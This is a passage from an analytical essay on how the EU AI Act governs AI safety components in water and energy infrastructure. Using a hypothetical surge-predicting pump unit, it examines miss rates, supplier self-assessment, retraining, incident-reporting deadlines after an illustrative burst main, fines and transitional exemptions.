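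Cherifi (2026) proposes a more ambitious use in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*. His company's system runs language models beside electric vehicle chargers and lets them fix faults without human approval when their confidence is high enough. In a controlled test on 18,000 labelled incidents, the system resolved 78% by itself and diagnosed 87.6% correctly.

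Getting about one diagnosis in eight wrong may be acceptable for restarting a charger that has lost its connection. If each wrong diagnosis counted as a failure on demand, that rate would be too high even for SIL 1, though most of these errors probably endanger nobody. Cherifi argues that people could not handle 500 incidents a day on a network of 10,000 stations, which is a good reason to automate routine repairs. But circuit breakers and other conventional protection should stay outside the model's control.

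The same paper estimates the availability of a remote model by multiplying the availability of a cloud service (99.9%), a weak mobile connection (92%) and the local device (99.7%). The result is 91.6%, which the paper notes is optimistic because it assumes independent failures. A pump unit that relied on this chain would be unavailable for 8.4% of demands, which uses up most of a 1-in-10 allowance before counting any model errors.

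Language models have improved since the agencies published their guidance, so the objection that they invent answers may weaken, but the difficulty of testing them is more likely to last. A general-purpose model accepts an enormous variety of inputs, its answers can vary from one run to the next, and its developer may replace it within months, so a supplier would have to test each new version. A small model trained only on pressure and flow would be much easier to test for the same job.

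### Does AI catch what fixed limits miss?

A learned model could act earlier than the pressure switch and detect combinations of readings that are dangerous even though each reading is normal. If it works independently of the switch, even a model that misses 1 surge in 10 would make bursts ten times rarer.

Measured evidence for this advantage is scarce. CISA and its partners expect that operators with mature processes can move from fixed set points towards anomaly detection, but they give no measured case of a learned detector catching a hazard that fixed limits missed. The detection rates from the water testbeds don't show how many of the attacks ordinary alarms would also have caught. The Samotics burst detector works on buried pipes without sensors, where a pressure limit could not work, but a buyer would want to know how many bursts it misses.

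Fixed limits are also a weak baseline for judging a learned detector. A learned detector can notice a stuck level sensor that would stop a tank's overflow cut-out from working, but so can a short conventional program that compares inflow with outflow. CISA advises operators to check whether an established technique would work before they choose AI. A supplier should therefore compare its model with the best simple program as well as with the old fixed-limit alarm.

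CISA's own example of such an assessment shows how easily a buyer can overlook the main question, which is how many failures the system may miss. The example covers an invented system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets for cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires false alarms to be rare, but sets no limit on missed failures. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early.

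A water company could get better evidence by connecting the pump unit to its sensors but not yet to the pump. The existing devices would keep protecting the main, and the records would show which surges the unit predicted and how long before the switch acted. The company could run a simple program on the same data for comparison. A year's trial across 50 waterworks would record about 50 surges. If the unit predicted 45 of them, its true miss rate would probably lie between 3% and 22%, so the trial could not show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10. It would still show whether the switch had also handled the five missed surges badly.

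## From self-assessment to incident report: who checks the system

After a year's trial of the example pump unit, the supplier alone decides under the AI Act whether the evidence is good enough to sell the unit. No outside body checks an infrastructure system for compliance with the Act before it goes into service, so authorities depend heavily on what companies tell them afterwards.

### Before the unit goes on sale

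Besides Article 15, six articles describe what the supplier must do first. The European Union's text of the 2026 amendments changes only two of them, with little effect on a pump unit.

| Article | What the supplier does for the pump unit | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identifies how the unit could cause harm or fail to prevent it, then reduces those risks | None |
| 10, data | Checks that its data represent the mains where customers will use the unit | New rules on sensitive personal data, irrelevant to pressure readings |
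| 11, technical documentation | Records the design, the data, the tests and the unit's limits | A simplified form for small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger |
| 12, logs | Makes the unit record events automatically | None |
| 13, instructions | Tells the water company how to use the unit and how accurate it is | None |
| 14, human oversight | Lets trained staff understand the unit, override it and switch it off | None |

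Article 9 requires the supplier to remove dangers through design where it can, for instance by limiting how abruptly the unit stops the pump. Warnings and training come last. The supplier must also test the unit against thresholds it set beforehand. If it allowed 10 missed surges in 100 and the unit misses 14, it cannot then raise the limit to 15. These thresholds provide the number that Article 15 leaves out, but nobody outside the company has to agree to them.

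Data can be unrepresentative even when every record is correct. If 380 of the supplier's 400 recorded surges come from plastic mains, where pressure waves travel slowly, the other 20 are weak evidence of how a unit will perform on a steel main. The supplier can record more surges from steel mains or sell the unit only for plastic ones.

A pressure surge passes in seconds, so a log with one reading a minute would miss it. The unit should save detailed readings when it predicts a surge and also whenever pressure jumps suddenly, whatever the model predicts. If only predictions triggered detailed recording, there would be no detailed record of the surges the model missed, which are the failures investigators most need to understand.

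Since nobody could approve each stop in time, human oversight of this unit means reviewing its past decisions and switching it off if they look wrong.

### Assessment without an outside body

The supplier then carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The supplier verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the unit after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and keeps the documents for ten years.

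The rules for biometric systems, such as face recognition, are stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or official common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body (a government-designated assessor) must assess the system. Article 43(2) prescribes self-assessment for infrastructure systems whether or not standards exist. The delay in writing standards therefore leads to outside assessment for face recognition but not for the pump unit.

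Article 43(6) lets the Commission require outside assessment for infrastructure without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It would have some preparation to do first, because the 2026 amendments added a list of the kinds of AI for which governments can designate notified bodies, and the only Annex III uses on it are biometric.

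### Registration and fundamental rights

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a largely public EU database. For infrastructure, Article 49(5) instead requires registration "at national level" (European Commission, *Article 49*). It does not specify who registers the system, what information they give or who can see it. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database tells providers to contact their national authorities.

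If a supplier decides that a listed infrastructure system is exempt under Article 6(3), for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, the system goes into the EU database, where the public can look it up. Because of the exception, the public may have no access to the entry for a high-risk system. If the supplier decides that its product isn't a safety component at all, it registers nothing.

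The drafting of Article 26(8) also creates a problem for public waterworks. It forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is not in the EU database. Infrastructure systems are never in that database, so a literal reading would bar public authorities from using any of them. The ban is more sensibly read as covering only systems that have to be registered there.

The water company does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is done before a system's first use to identify whose rights it might harm. Article 27 requires one from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services, but exempts infrastructure safety components. The 2026 amendments changed only its paragraphs on reusing data protection assessments and on the questionnaire template, so the exemption still applies.

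### When the utility is also the provider

A utility that builds its own pump unit is both provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The same applies if it pays a contractor to develop the unit and then uses it under its own name.

A utility can also become the provider of a system that it bought. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways:

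- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using an energy optimiser to prevent surges.

Under the amended article, the original supplier must then hand over documentation, explain known ways the system fails and give technical access for testing. It owes no such help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A water company that repurposes an optimiser sold on those terms may therefore have all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

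Eurelectric asked whether a company that develops its own AI must also do the fundamental rights assessment. It does not have to for an infrastructure safety component, whatever its role. Eurelectric had also warned that the paperwork could make companies abandon useful algorithms, and this complaint is stronger. If documenting and testing a unit costs €200,000, a supplier with 50 customers can spread the cost at €4,000 per customer, while a utility that builds one unit for itself pays the full amount. The simplified documentation form may help a small waterworks but not a national grid company.

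In-house tools still need documentation, perhaps more than commercial ones, because no other customer is likely to find their faults. Utilities would do better to reduce the cost by developing a tool together and sharing the tests, though each would still have to test it on its own network.

### Using and retraining the unit

The deployer has fewer duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the water company must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the company owns the flow meter, then the company, not the supplier, is therefore responsible for calibrating it.

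The company must keep the logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. With one dangerous surge a year, six months of logs will often contain none, so the company needs to keep this unit's logs for much longer.

If the company has reason to think that the unit may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authority and suspend its use. Suspending the pump unit is easy because the main can carry water without it. Suspending the AI speed controller would be much harder because the station can't run without a speed controller. A company that buys an AI controller needs a tested manual mode so that it can comply without risking the town's water supply.

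The supplier has to collect and analyse data from its customers under a monitoring plan. The 2024 text required the Commission to set a binding template for this plan. The 2026 amendments replaced that with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

Retraining may invalidate the original assessment. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if the unit stays with the same customer. The article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance for systems that keep learning after sale. The pump unit is retrained at the supplier's office, so this exemption may not cover it, but the general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes.

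The supplier could therefore include yearly retraining in its first assessment, subject to conditions. These might be that the retrained version uses no new sensors, serves no new purpose and misses no more surges than the previous version on a fixed set of 500. If the old version missed 10 and the new one misses 12, the supplier would have to reassess the new version or withhold it, even though the difference could be chance. If the plan allowed only for "improvements to the model", every future change would count as planned and the rule would never require a new assessment.

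*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently and reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines will also matter to water companies, because a company that retrains the unit on its own data without involving the supplier may become the unit's provider.

### What counts as a serious incident

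Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products after sale. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but no infrastructure system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
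- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists contaminated water, destroyed equipment that is not readily available, and a substation that takes years to replace as signs of irreversibility. Power was back in nearly all of Spain and Portugal the morning after the Iberian blackout. If an AI system had caused that blackout, the disruption itself might not have qualified as a serious incident, although any resulting deaths would have. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition's vague terms.

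The test for property damage is also uncertain. The Commission proposes that the damage must make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price, but the draft does not specify whether the property is the whole 2-kilometre main or only the six metres of pipe that burst. If the main cost €1 million, a €30,000 repair would be 3% of its price but far more than the price of the six metres.

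A supplier may also dispute whether a missed surge is a malfunction. The Commission's draft definition includes failing to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation, so a supplier that declared a miss rate of 1 in 10 could argue that one miss is within specification. That argument should fail, because the draft also covers any function that doesn't perform as intended and gives misclassification as an example.

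Near misses go unreported. Suppose 50 waterworks use the unit and each has one surge a year. If the unit misses 1 surge in 10 and the pressure switch independently fails 1 time in 100, then without the relief valve there would be five missed surges a year but only one burst in 20 years. The authority might wait that long for a report. Only the supplier's own monitoring would reveal the repeated failures, and only if the water companies tell the supplier each time the switch has to act.

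### One burst main and its deadlines

At 6:10 on Tuesday 10 October 2028, a valve closes suddenly on the example main. The AI unit misses the surge, the switch acts too late and the relief valve sticks. The pipe bursts, 3,000 homes lose water and dirty groundwater enters the main. The control room realises at 7:00 how serious the incident is, and at 15:00 a technician finds in the logs that the unit never predicted a surge.

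On 18 October, a laboratory links a customer's hospital stay to the water. The customer dies two days later. Both companies learn of each development on the day it happens.

| Deadline | What is due | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October, 7:00 | Notification under the CER Directive and early warning under NIS2 (24 hours) | Water company |
| 11 October, 15:00 | Notice to the supplier, then to the AI Act authority ("immediately", which the draft takes as 24 hours) | Water company |
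| 12 October | AI Act report, if the disruption is serious and irreversible (two days) | Supplier |
| 13 October, 7:00 | Full NIS2 notification (72 hours) | Water company |
| 30 October | AI Act report of the death (ten days) | Supplier |
| 2 November | AI Act report of the serious harm to health, had the customer survived (15 days) | Supplier |
| 13 November | Final NIS2 report, if the full notification went in on 13 October (one month) | Water company |

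The AI Act's deadlines are the latest a supplier may report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the supplier must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. On 12 October it may not yet be clear whether flushing the pipe will remove the contamination, and the Commission's draft recommends an initial report in that situation.

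The supplier will want to correct the model quickly, since 49 other waterworks use it. But it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. When staff at the heating plant in Poland reset the controllers, they erased the logs that investigators needed. The water company should therefore copy the model, its settings and the readings before anyone installs a new version.

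All the supplier's entries in the table depend on Article 73(9). Under it, providers of Annex III systems have to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they are "subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The European Commission concludes in its draft that this covers every system under Annex III point 2, because the CER Directive and NIS2 apply to the same sectors. The supplier would then not have to report the burst main, even after the death.

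The exemption depends on the provider's duties rather than the customer's sector, so that reading does not fit the text. The water company reports under those laws, but the supplier may not be subject to them. Even if NIS2 covers the supplier as a manufacturer, its duty concerns disruption to its own services. The exemption does suit a utility that built its own unit, because it would otherwise have to report one event under three laws.

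The Commission's approach avoids duplicate reports, but the two reports would serve different purposes. NIS2 authorities deal with the utility's network, while a market surveillance authority can make the supplier correct or withdraw all 50 units. Under the draft, that authority might hear of the burst only through the water company's Article 26 notice.

The draft lists an AI that cuts power to low-income areas first as an example of what infrastructure providers would still report. Such discrimination should be reported, but it is strange to require this when a fatal accident doesn't have to be reported, especially in a field where the Act doesn't require operators to assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand.

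The European Commission's consultation on the draft ended on 7 November 2025, according to its announcement, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of a final version. A supplier should plan to report incidents until a final text clearly exempts it.

### Supervision and fines

National authorities supervise infrastructure AI. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office solely responsible for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not for critical infrastructure systems under Annex III point 2. If an AI developer sold a pump controller based on its own language model, a national authority would still supervise it. That authority would need staff who understand both machine-learning models and water networks. After the amendments, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported that several Member States had yet to name authorities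 for certain AI systems.

Annexa (2026), a compliance website, gives the maximum fines as €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. In each case, the limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A utility group with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million for breaching high-risk duties. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to companies just above medium size, so the maximum for a supplier with a turnover of €100 million fell from €15 million to €3 million.

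Articles 25(2) and 25(4) are now on the list of duties that can lead to the larger fines, so a supplier that refuses to hand over documentation risks such a fine. Because Article 73 is not on that list, the penalty for failing to report an incident depends mainly on national law, as does whether a public waterworks can be fined at all.

### Systems already in use

The transitional exemption in Article 111(2) covers operators as well as suppliers, so a water company that installed its unit before 2 December 2027 has no duties under Article 26 until the design changes significantly. This partly addresses Eurelectric's complaint, because algorithms already in control rooms can keep running without new paperwork.

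It remains unclear whether retraining ends the exemption. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But whether a modification is substantial depends on what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, and an old unit never had one. On a strict reading, every retraining would therefore be unplanned. It is more practical to ask whether the new version has a new purpose or introduces new risks.

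The exemption also gives companies a reason not to update their models. A water company may need to retrain a model after replacing a pipe, but doing so could make all the high-risk duties apply at once. The AI Office's guidelines should make clear that retraining a model only to keep it accurate, with the same inputs and purpose, does not end the exemption.

Article 111(2) sets the final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, although McCann FitzGerald describes it as a rule for systems that those authorities use. A supplier that has marketed its unit to municipal waterworks therefore shouldn't assume that the date concerns only its customers. The Act does not define "public authority", so a water company that a city owns but runs as a private-law company may or may not count as one. Such a company should settle the question with its regulator well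 before 2030, since replacing equipment at dozens of pumping stations can take years.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

Article 43(2) assigns self-assessment to the provider, which is often a software supplier. This limits one argument for self-assessment, that infrastructure companies know their systems better than any outsider. A water engineer will certainly understand a water main better than a general AI assessor, but the operator's expertise counts only if the operator built the AI system or insists on its own tests.

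Secrecy is a better argument for keeping the register out of public view than for excluding outside assessors. A list of which waterworks rely on which AI would help an attacker choose a target. But assessors can work under a duty of confidentiality, as the contractors who maintain control systems already do. They can also examine most of a pump unit at the supplier's laboratory without learning where any customer's pipes run.

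The shortage of assessors is currently the most persuasive reason not to require them. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for the amendments. A notified body asked to examine the pump unit today would also lack a finished standard on robustness or cybersecurity. It might spend months checking documents and add little to what the supplier already knew. If assessors were required immediately, useful protective systems could be delayed while water mains kept bursting.

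This supports self-assessment only as a temporary arrangement. A supplier that chooses its own threshold, runs its own tests and profits from a pass has an obvious conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 has long addressed this by requiring more independent assessors at higher safety integrity levels, from an independent person at the lowest level to an independent organisation at the highest. The AI Act has no such scale for infrastructure.

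The Commission could use Article 43(6) to require outside assessment only where an operator relies on the AI to reach its safety target. Suppliers could still assess their own systems where conventional protection is already sufficient and the AI only adds to it. A supplier often doesn't know which way a customer will use its system, but it could state in the instructions which use it has had assessed. Until the Commission acts, a water company can require an independent test in the purchase contract.

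An outside assessment would still miss any system that its supplier had wrongly classified as outside the rule. A supplier that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons and register the system, which gives an authority something to check. But the supplier of the AI speed controller might instead conclude from the Commission's draft that its product is not a safety component. It would then not have to register the product, justify its classification in writing or report incidents under the Act. The authority might learn of the controller only after it had caused a water main to burst. Extending the duty to document and register to AI that directly controls pumps, valves or breakers at critical entities would close most of this gap, and suppliers would have to fill in a short form for each product.
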